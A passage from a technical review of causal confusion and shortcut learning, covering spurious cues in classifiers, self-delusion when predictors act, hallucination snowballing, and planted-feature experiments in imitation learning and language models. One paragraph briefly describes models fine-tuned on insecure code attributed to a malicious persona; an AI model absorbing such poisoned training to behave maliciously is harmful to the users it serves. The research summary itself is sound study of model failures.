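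In real images the cause is something like a shape, spread over many pixels. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to digit images that had no cue, the norm grew with the number of images. They don't explain this growth, but they suspect that larger datasets contain more hard cases. Because the norm grows with the number of images, classifying the few counterexamples by shape takes a much smaller norm than classifying the whole dataset that way, a gap they call geometric skew.

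Suppose that classifying the whole dataset by shape takes a norm of 10, that classifying the counterexamples by shape takes a norm of 2 without putting any majority example on the wrong side, and that the cue is always +1 or −1. A classifier could give the cue a weight of 1, which is enough for the majority. The cue then lowers each counterexample's score by 1, so shape has to contribute 2, which doubles its norm to 4. The total norm is √(1² + 4²) = 4.12, far below the 10 needed to classify everything by shape.

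The max-margin classifier's norm therefore cannot exceed 4.12. If the classifier gives the cue a weight of w, shape must contribute at least 1 − w to the score on every example, which takes a norm of at least 10(1 − w). So w is at least 0.59. The hardest majority examples have a score of exactly 1, and reversing the cue lowers it by at least 1.18, which makes the prediction wrong.

A similar argument gives an upper bound on the cue's weight, w. Shape has to contribute 1 + w on the counterexamples, and the norm needed for this cannot exceed 10. If the counterexamples were so varied that classifying them by shape took a norm of 9, then 9(1 + w) could be at most 10, so w could be at most about 0.11.

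Duplicating a training example does not change the max-margin classifier, so statistical skew cannot explain why that classifier relies on a cue. When Nagarajan and colleagues strengthened the correlation between the cue and the label in the digit images used for training, the classifier's accuracy on images with the cue reversed fell steadily. They found the same problem in obesity data, where the cue was whether a person travelled by public transport. After training on 581 examples in which the cue matched the label and 10 in which it did not, the classifier was right on 99.5% of matching test cases and 57.2% of the others.

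The cue need not visibly correlate with the label. In another experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, with about 20 green ones among 18,000. A neural network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points on green test images. Their explanation is that subtracting one colour channel from the other leaves a copy of the original picture, with its sign reversed in green images. Accuracy fell less when a tenth of the training images were green.

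### What weakens each mechanism

New counterexamples weaken both mechanisms, because they bring the cue's average product with the label closer to zero and raise the norm needed to classify the counterexamples by shape. Copies of old counterexamples reduce only statistical skew. In the two-feature case, sampling each counterexample 19 times as often would leave the cue with no weight after the first step, but it would not change the max-margin classifier.

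Longer training reduces statistical skew, at the logarithmic rate in the table, but doesn't reduce geometric skew. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a perfect feature, a cue that was right 90% of the time and 298 features of pure noise. The cue's values were ten times as large as the perfect feature's, so the cue needed only a small weight. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored under 40% on test data where the cue was usually wrong. It had used the cue to classify most training examples and the noise features to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with fewer features than examples would use only the perfect feature if it had to give every training example the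 same score for its correct label, and they propose losses that penalise overly high scores.

New counterexamples are easier to make for images than for text. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 study of the same problem, mentions masking the grass behind a cow, but notes that the equivalent in language modelling may be unclear.

None of these measures supplies a missing cause. Training for longer on the shorts data would only bring the model closer to 0.835. Adding more examples of people who wore shorts and bought nothing would lower its prediction, but the new figure would depend on how the data was sampled, not on the weather. Kirk and Krueger's claim that more data of the same kind won't help is therefore strongest for missing causes. When the cause is visible, more data can help if it includes new counterexamples.

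### From linear classifiers to neural networks

In practice the cue is often simpler than the cause, unlike in the two-feature example, where they are equally simple. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the label, but a third input, the cue, usually equals it. The network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. It then scores the majority of examples, where the cue matches the label, so highly that they produce almost no gradient, and it stops making progress on the real rule. If counterexamples are rare enough, the network's accuracy on them approaches zero, even with enough data to learn the rule if the cue were absent.

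The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink as the number of inputs grows. For fixed shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations and a simplified model of one neuron. In the simulations, with enough counterexamples, some neurons learned the real rule while others kept the cue. Retraining only the last layer is meant to exploit this situation. In the simplified model, if λ is the share of counterexamples, the real rule gains strength at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). That rate is 0.28 with 5% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%.

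These results are for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small network trained with a simplified version of Adam uses two informative features, while one trained with gradient descent uses only the simpler one. In the paper's experiments, Adam also did better than gradient descent on six datasets with misleading cues.

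The choice of optimiser matters in the two-feature example. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient, so it would give the cue and the causal feature equal weight, a worse ratio than 0.9 to 1. But if every step used only signs, the cue's weight would level off near 1.47 while the causal feature's kept growing by a full step each time, so the cue's relative weight would fall as 1/t instead of 1/ln t. This is only a rough guide because Adam also averages over past gradients, but it suggests that statistical skew may fade much faster in language models than the table implies.

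### Next-token prediction

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and the same context can have several correct continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that part of the max-margin result still holds in this setting. Gradient descent matches the relative frequencies of the tokens that follow each context in the data. In the remaining directions, the weights grow without limit towards a max-margin solution adapted to this task. The result assumes a linear model and a fixed representation of each context, so it does not cover how transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn their features.

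Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study that learning in a one-layer transformer. Each training sequence consists of filler, a trigger token, an answer, an equal amount of filler and the trigger again, and the model has to produce the answer. It can find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, which always works. It can also copy the token at the middle position, which works only when the two stretches of filler are equally long. Both rules give the right answer on every training sequence, so the training data contains no counterexamples to the positional rule.

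Which rule the model learns depends on how varied the filler lengths are. Every sequence strengthens the link from the trigger to the token after it, whereas each length of filler strengthens a different link between positions. Kawata and colleagues measure the variety by dividing each length's share of the data by that length, then dividing the largest result by the sum of the results. This ratio is 1 if every sequence has the same length of filler and 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common. They prove that the model learns the general rule when the ratio is below a threshold roughly proportional to 1 over the number of different triggers, and fails on some new sequences when the ratio is well above it. The proof covers only one large gradient step for each set of weights, but a three-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way with a variant of Adam showed the same trend, with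 a less sharp transition. Varied data can therefore keep a model from relying on a cue that no example contradicts, if the variety splits the cue into many weak ones.

The reverse can happen in fine-tuning, where the cue may be uniform and the task varied. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) discuss models fine-tuned on insecure code supposedly written by a malicious persona. The coding problems differ but the persona stays the same, so its contributions to the gradient add up in one direction. They assume these contributions are also much larger than the task's, and prove that the strongest direction in the weight change is then approximately the persona's.

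Transformers also seem to learn simple associations first. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a small transformer on sequences where a trigger was followed half the time by a fixed generic token and half the time by a token that the model had to find earlier in the sequence. The model learned to predict the generic token within very few steps and learned to find the earlier token later. In Pythia-1B, a small pretrained language model, simplifying some of the weights lowered the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. This is not evidence of causal confusion, because "the" is also a good continuation, though it resembles a cue hiding a better answer. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) likewise finds that a shallow transformer learns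 its output layer before its attention, which selects earlier tokens, and adds that theorists still know little about how attention develops.

A language model that can guess the next word from a cue may still learn the cause, because the cause helps to predict later words. A classifier with only one label lacks this extra training signal, so little gradient remains for learning the cause once a cue explains the label. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces how transformers come to compute features that appear redundant for the next token, and estimates how much the prediction of later tokens contributes.

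## Theory: what goes wrong when a predictor starts to act

A model that predicts its training data as well as possible can still fail once its own outputs become part of its input. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace this to facts that only the recorded expert could see. The expert's actions carry information about those facts, so a good predictor learns to infer the facts from the actions. When the model picks the actions itself, they carry no such information, but the model may still infer the facts from them. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The driving network did something similar when it treated an unlit brake light as evidence that it should not brake, although the light was off because the network itself had not braked.

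### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box someone opens, and O what is inside it. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows Θ always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from records of A and O but not Θ.

In half the records the expert opens box 1, in the other half the expert opens box 2, and all of them end with a prize. The model therefore learns that P(A=1) = P(A=2) = ½ and that P(O=prize | A) = 1. Both are correct as predictions about the expert. The prize is certain because the expert's choice reveals its location: P(Θ=1 | A=1) = 1.

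Now the model has to choose. Sampling from P(A) amounts to tossing a coin, and suppose the coin picks box 1. If the model conditions on A=1, as it did with the expert's choices, it predicts a prize with probability 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2. But a coin toss says nothing about where the prize is, so the real chance is:

P(O=prize | do(A=1)) = P(Θ=1) × 1 + P(Θ=2) × 0 = ½

Once the box is open, the model can update its estimate of Θ. The two ways of treating the choice give:

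as the expert's choice: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the formula with this term gives 0/0, because no expert in the records found a frog. Without the term, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 2.

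When the expert sometimes errs, the delusion can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by giving each machine a 0.20 probability of being the best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds on machine 3, against any other single machine, by three. But a model that also counts its own choice as the expert's multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double. Its probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 0.33, when it should have fallen to 0.08. A win would have multiplied the odds by 18, so playing a machine always raises the model's confidence in it, and only playing other machines can lower it.

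In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, a model that conditioned on its own choices settled on a bad machine twice, while a model that treated its choices as interventions ended up on the best machine all three times.

### When the problem vanishes, and what the correction needs

If the model can see Θ, or can infer it with certainty from the context, its choice adds no information about Θ, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same prediction. A context that only hints at Θ helps less. Suppose a note names the right box nine times out of ten. A model that imitates the expert will follow the note 90% of the time and then predict a prize with probability 1, when the real chance is 0.9. The other 10% of the time, it will open the other box and again predict a prize with probability 1, when the real chance is 0.1.

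The correction also depends on knowing what causes what. If a conjuror waited for the choice and then slipped the prize into the chosen box, the records would look the same, even if they included Θ, but the model's certainty would be justified. As with the two explanations of the ice-cream records, we can't tell from any amount of such data which explanation is true.

Missing information explains why the model cannot find the prize, but not why it is certain that it has. A forecaster who knew as little about the boxes, but knew that a coin flip had chosen one, would put the chance of having found the prize at ½. Self-delusion therefore meets the test for causal confusion, because someone with the same information about the world would have drawn a different conclusion. The windowless forecaster in the ice-cream example did not meet this test.

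Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model makes its own choice and the expert then reveals what they would have done. Training pushes the model to predict the expert's answer, while the model's own choice stays in its history. The method needs an expert available during training, and they call the problem open when only a fixed record is available. If the model opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the record does not show what would have happened after opening box 1. Switching to another record that begins with box 1 does not help, because the prize may have been somewhere else when that record was made.

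### Miscalibration and performative prediction

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the action itself. If h is what the expert knew, then P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h). Sampling an action from P(x) is therefore equivalent to guessing h and acting as if one had observed it. Experts seldom ask about things they already know, so a model that clones them will seldom ask either, and its behaviour will not show that it has guessed.

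Treating actions as interventions does not fix this part. An expert who could have paid to peek into the boxes never would have, so a faithful imitator never will, even if it correctly puts the chance of a prize at ½. The post adds that the problem can arise even when nothing is hidden. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its human demonstrators will use a calculator too rarely.

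Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. A bank that charges more to borrowers it expects to default makes default more likely. Self-delusion can occur without this effect, for example when opening a box does not move the prize. The two problems occur together when a model's text is published on the web and included in later training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that relearning from such data would only confirm the model's delusions.

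### Errors that lead to more errors

For a language model, the hidden facts include whatever writers knew but did not write down. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human text, a name is good evidence of who the author was, because people who name an author usually know. The model may therefore treat its own guess as evidence and continue as if Maxwell were the author. Zhang and colleagues (2023) described a similar pattern, which they called hallucination snowballing, in which language models gave a wrong answer and then defended it with claims they could identify as false in isolation.

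Models give some false answers partly by chance, when they could also have given the correct one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters at the step that decides the answer. In 16% to 47% of false outputs, depending on the model, the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2 at that step.

False claims also tend to come in runs. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and checked each claim against the web. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Over the same range, the share of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29, which implies that the share after an unsupported one fell from about 0.80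 to 0.50. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, but its accuracy dropped more after an unsupported claim.

A model may make runs of errors simply because it knows little about the topic. Chakrabarti found the effect even in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which makes this explanation less likely, although some passages within an answer may be harder than others. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model's probabilities to suppress words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this after the first false claim reduced later false claims by 35% to 74%. But the first false claim stayed in the text, and the stronger model's probabilities reflected its own knowledge, so the experiment does not show that the weaker model had treated its false claim as evidence.

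In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's earlier answers. On each turn, the model had to look up a number in a list it could see and add it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so one mistake did not make every later answer wrong. The larger the share of errors they planted, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, so greater size had largely solved the problem of long inputs, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

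The hidden fact could have been the kind of writer producing the text. It cannot have been a number, because the list and the instructions were both visible. A history full of mistakes is good evidence of a careless writer, who will probably make more. Kirk and Krueger mention this version of self-delusion. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that repeated wrong answers strengthen the learned association between certain words and the wrong outcome. Sinha and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

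### Self-delusion or a habit of consistency

One way to distinguish self-delusion from a habit of consistency is to vary who wrote the words the model reads. In self-delusion, the model treats its own words as if an informed person had written them, so the same words should influence it at least as much when an informed person really did. If the model has only learned to be consistent, its own words should influence it more than anyone else's.

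*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own reply. Some errors were as simple as giving 3 for 1 + 1, where no hidden fact could be involved. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap, so the models could correct the errors but usually did not do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to the fine-tuning data, which rarely include self-corrections.

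This is good evidence of a habit, but the comparison is imperfect because, as Tsui acknowledges, an error in the model's reply comes in the middle of a turn, while an error in the user's message comes before a new turn. Planted errors may also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui showed models errors they had made unprompted, as if someone else had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

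Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, changed the stated author of a position without changing the position itself. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and could then reconsider, in most cases after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first choice and 13.1% when they showed it. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was on average 0.21 higher than the evidence justified, compared with 0.001 when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, but the model's confidence would rise in this way if it counted its own choice as evidence.

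When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a drive towards self-consistency.

That conclusion is plausible but does not rule out self-delusion. The prompt described the other model as similar in size, which does not suggest expertise. But in fine-tuning data, the writer of the assistant's reply often knew the answer, so a predictor may have learned to trust whatever appears in the reply. A better test would attribute the visible answer to someone who had looked up the city.

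Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues fits Ortega's theory better than a general tendency to stick with earlier answers. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own original answers 8.8% of the time. As the theory predicts, an earlier choice had much less influence when the relevant fact was easy to see. But the models Tsui tested often failed to correct equally obvious errors, so both mechanisms may be at work, in proportions that vary with the model and the format.

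A model can also be pulled towards consistency with a claim it did not make. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a questioner asks about an object that is not in a picture, and models tend to continue in later turns as if the object were there, even though they have the picture.

#### Agents and their guesses

Sinha and colleagues also report that past errors lead to new ones in benchmarks where agents shop online or do text-based household tasks. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle early on one interpretation and keep it for the rest of a run. It measures this by how similar a model's activations are at the same step across repeated runs. Similar activations can show that runs have converged, but not whether the agent mistook a guess for an observation.

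*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) recorded how probable a research agent considered each of its hypotheses before and after testing. Evidence moved some hypotheses across 50%, but none of those that started above 70%, all of which the agent judged to be supported. The agent may have been treating its guesses as established, or its confident guesses may have been good ones. Because the agent interpreted the evidence itself, we cannot tell from its verdicts which explanation is right.

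### Training on the model's own outputs

Training on its own choices helps a model only if the recorded outcomes were actually observed. Suppose the prize-or-frog model opens many boxes and then trains on records of what it found. Half of those records show a frog, so a model trained only on them correctly predicts a prize with probability 0.5. If the expert's records make up half of the data and aren't labeled as the expert's, the prediction is 0.75, which is wrong for both the expert and the model. If the model writes down the outcome it expects without opening the box, every record shows a prize and the prediction stays at 1.

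Douglas and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were the same in every game, while the other five varied and only the recorded experts knew them. After training on expert play, the model had a delusion score, which measures the gap between the predicted and real chances that the lock will open, of 1.39. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures labeled, which removed most of its false confidence and lowered the score to 0.18. This retraining didn't reveal the code, and the model opened the lock about as often as before (17.1%, compared with 16.3%).

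Douglas and colleagues also describe a fault in how a predictor accounts for its own future actions. In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that starts with diamonds loses, and any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time. Among random players who win, only a third start with diamonds, because most players who start that way later choose hearts and lose. A model that imitates winning players therefore starts with diamonds a third of the time, even though it would go on to choose diamonds twice more and win. If it repeatedly retrains on its own wins, that share rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and turns, if the starting policy gives every action some chance.

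They name full-scale language models as a next step for experiments. The existing evidence from such models is indirect and comes from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. However, their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models that were not in thinking mode. So the thinking models may have ignored their past answers rather than learned to interpret them correctly.

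Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no tendency to leave their own errors uncorrected. Training on a model's own outputs was not essential for this, since fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 recorded examples of reasoning from other models, many of which contained corrections, reduced the gap by 76%. This passive training teaches a habit of checking without any feedback on the model's own guesses. Reasoning training does not always stop a model from favoring its earlier answer, however. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview also changed its answer less often when it could see its first choice.

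## Experiments that plant a misleading feature

Several results on self-delusion fit two explanations because nobody knew which feature of the text the model was responding to. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a misleading feature in the data.

### A marker of the previous action

De Haan and colleagues first used this method to study causal confusion in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The others are the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its behaviour, and trained networks to copy it.

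The experiments compared two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same recordings of an expert. One network also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the state description in MountainCar and Hopper, and as a digit drawn on the picture in the Atari games. The other received random noise in place of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered picture in the Atari games.

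All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With more recordings, the networks without the marker approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the marker had a lower error on held-out recordings but played worse, so choosing between the two networks by that error would have meant picking the one that played worse.

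Statistics on the recordings could not identify the marker either. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action. The two real state variables gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the marker gave 0.654. When they accounted for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03. A standard test for causes would therefore have rejected all three inputs, including the two that the expert used. The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the current state, so the current state adds no information. De Haan and colleagues found the real causes only by letting candidate policies act or by asking the expert.

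Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. They point out that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is not hidden. With unlimited recordings of every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, behaviour cloning would find the right policy. They blame the failure on limited data or an inadequate network, made worse by feedback, because the network relies on a feature that predicts well until its own mistakes change that feature. They accept that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

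The paired networks are still good evidence that relying on the marker caused the failure, whatever the failure is called. Spencer and colleagues object to the idea that the recordings could not have taught the right policy, and de Haan and colleagues' results partly support them, since more recordings closed the gap in some tasks. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn to rely on a misleading cue even when the true cause is visible in the data, but they do not test Kirk and Krueger's claim about causes that are missing from it.

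### Driving with a record of the past

In many real tasks, a short history reveals the previous action, so nobody needs to plant it. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each network received the view from the front of the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's past path or a road map.

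| Top of the plan | Added to the plan | Error on held-out driving | Distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 |
| Direction of travel | Past path | 0.834 | 144.92 |
| Direction of travel | Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 |
| North | Nothing | 0.969 | 235.85 |
| North | Past path | 0.853 | 96.70 |
| North | Road map | 0.975 | 213.79 |

(Wang and colleagues call the error "perplexity" but describe it as a negative log-likelihood. A perplexity in the usual sense cannot be below 1.) In an intervention, the game took over because the car had been stuck or stationary for 30 seconds. With the past path, collisions per 100 metres also rose, from 3.38 to 6.49 in the first version and from 2.46 to 6.60 in the second, although they varied widely between runs.

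The road map is a useful comparison because adding any input might make a network drive worse. Adding the map shortened the distance between interventions by 19% in the first version and 9% in the second, while adding the past path shortened it by 46% and 59%. Only the past path improved prediction while making the driving worse, as one would expect of a misleading cue.

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic imitation learning. Wang and colleagues say that behaviour cloning tends to overfit to the expert's data. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because a past path contains useful information, such as the car's speed, as well as clues to the previous action, and nobody removed only the clues.

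### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, came closer to separating the two. They note that de Haan and colleagues had always added the previous action explicitly, and they tested whether networks would recover it from past observations on their own. They expected this to happen when the expert's successive actions are similar and the observations reveal them. A network that repeats its last action would stay stopped after a red light turned green, just as the network that relied on the brake light never braked.

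Researchers trained networks to control six simulated robots by imitating an expert, giving each network the two latest observations of the robot's joint positions but not their velocities. To measure how much the imitators copied their own past actions, they trained a second network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine. The prediction error was lower for the imitators than for the expert in every task, by a factor of about 3 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and nearly 40 for a humanoid. Imitators whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

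However, in five of the six tasks, imitators that saw two observations earned more on average than imitators that saw one. On HalfCheetah, the average reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Two successive positions reveal velocity, which is needed to control the robot, so the same observations contained both necessary information and a misleading cue.

Wen and colleagues then tried to remove only the cue. They trained an adversarial network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and trained the imitator to prevent this. The adversary also received the expert's current action, so training did not push the imitator to discard information that the two actions share. In Hopper, this raised the average reward from 293 to 683, even though the imitator's error in predicting held-out expert actions rose more than tenfold. This is strong evidence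 that the imitator had relied on the wrong information. Also limiting the total amount of information in its features raised the reward to 1,086. The expert earned 1,780, so removing the copying did not close the whole gap, even in a task chosen to bring out copying.

#### When history hurts for other reasons

De Haan and colleagues describe worse performance with more information as a "give-away symptom" of causal confusion. More recent work on robots suggests that this symptom can also have other causes. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise. Older policies trained by regression copied past actions too much. In the diffusion policies, each action depended much less on the previous one than in the demonstrations, yet a longer history still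 made them perform worse. Training them to predict past actions along with future ones improved their performance, although this encourages them to keep the information that Wen and colleagues' method removes.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found that a different architecture and more data removed much of the harm from longer histories. On a simple lifting task, a longer history did no harm, regardless of the amount of data. On two harder tasks, it did harm mainly when data was scarce. In tasks that required memory, the policies that moved the object usually remembered where to return it. When long-history policies failed, they generally failed at handling the object. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and note that the extent to which causal confusion affects diffusion policies has yet to be studied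 rigorously. A drop in performance after adding history is therefore weak evidence of causal confusion unless researchers also measure what information the policy uses.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in the training data of language models by tying sentence patterns (sequences of parts of speech) to subject areas. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" are meant to share a pattern, and the researchers report that a model may answer "France" to both.

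The researchers built 21,606 training examples from pairs of terms linked in Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. The pairs came from 17 relations covering places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own sentence pattern, worded neutrally so that it would not hint at the subject. For example, a sentence about a place and its country stated that the first "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second.

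Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly available language model, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then measured how often it completed a pair correctly in five wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, first with the pattern for the pair's own relation and then with a pattern from another area.

| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
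| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

In the first three rows, accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.94 with the familiar pattern and fell by 0.37 to 0.54 with the other one. The versions without instruction tuning gave similar results, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest. Because the models did almost equally well with synonyms and antonyms, Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

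The results do not fully support that conclusion. In the antonym version of the country sentence, the place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" from the country, which is much the same as having an association with it. The fourth row, which tests random words in the right pattern, is a bigger problem. By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on sentence patterns should also do well there, but accuracy was at most 0.24, so the part-of-speech sequence alone was not enough. The models may have relied partly on small words such as "is", "a" and "with", which the antonym version of the country sentence keeps and the random one replaces.

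#### Models that the researchers had not trained

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions used for fine-tuning. With synonyms, accuracy at classifying tweet sentiment fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B, from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. It stayed at 0.33 for Llama-4-Maverick.

Other results were less consistent. With random words, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the tweets rose from 0.25 to 0.44 in the supposedly unfamiliar patterns. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick's scores barely changed. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had memorised the answers. They confirmed only for OLMo-2-7B that the test tasks were in the training data, and call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models.

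The way they sorted the patterns also makes a drop likely. They didn't know which patterns each model had met with which examples, so they treated a pattern as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with the pattern's original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A model will tend to fail with a confusing instruction, and to fail again when synonyms replace some of its words, even if it has learned no link between patterns and subjects. The results for existing models are therefore much weaker evidence than those of the fine-tuning experiment, where the researchers assigned the patterns themselves.

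### Surnames and confident false answers

Planted correlations can also make a model state falsehoods with confidence. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. They linked surnames to attributes with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person received the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise one drawn at random from all possible values.

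The researchers trained small language models (11 million to 1.06 billion parameters) from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, using 50 templates for each person. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about people in those descriptions and to reply "I don't know" to questions about anyone else.

As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people, and this held at every size tested. False answers also more often matched the attribute assigned to the surname. Wang and colleagues tried to detect these answers using the model's uncertainty, its attention and probes of its internal activations. Some of these methods worked well at ρ = 0, but most were unreliable by ρ = 0.9. Detection also worsened in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that the researchers trained further on the invented people.

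Accuracy on questions about known people also fell, which is harder to explain. For an attribute linked to surnames, a model that always gave the surname's usual value would be right at least a fraction ρ of the time, so a stronger link should have made the questions easier. Perhaps training on refusals made the models decline questions about people they did know.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) uses this link between surnames and false answers to argue that hallucination is a causal failure, in which a model has learned P(Y | X) instead of P(Y | do(X)). The experiment is a poor example of this failure because the program that generated the people chose their surnames at random and then used them to set the attributes. Surnames therefore did cause attributes in the generated data, and P(attribute | surname) was the same as P(attribute |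 do(surname)).

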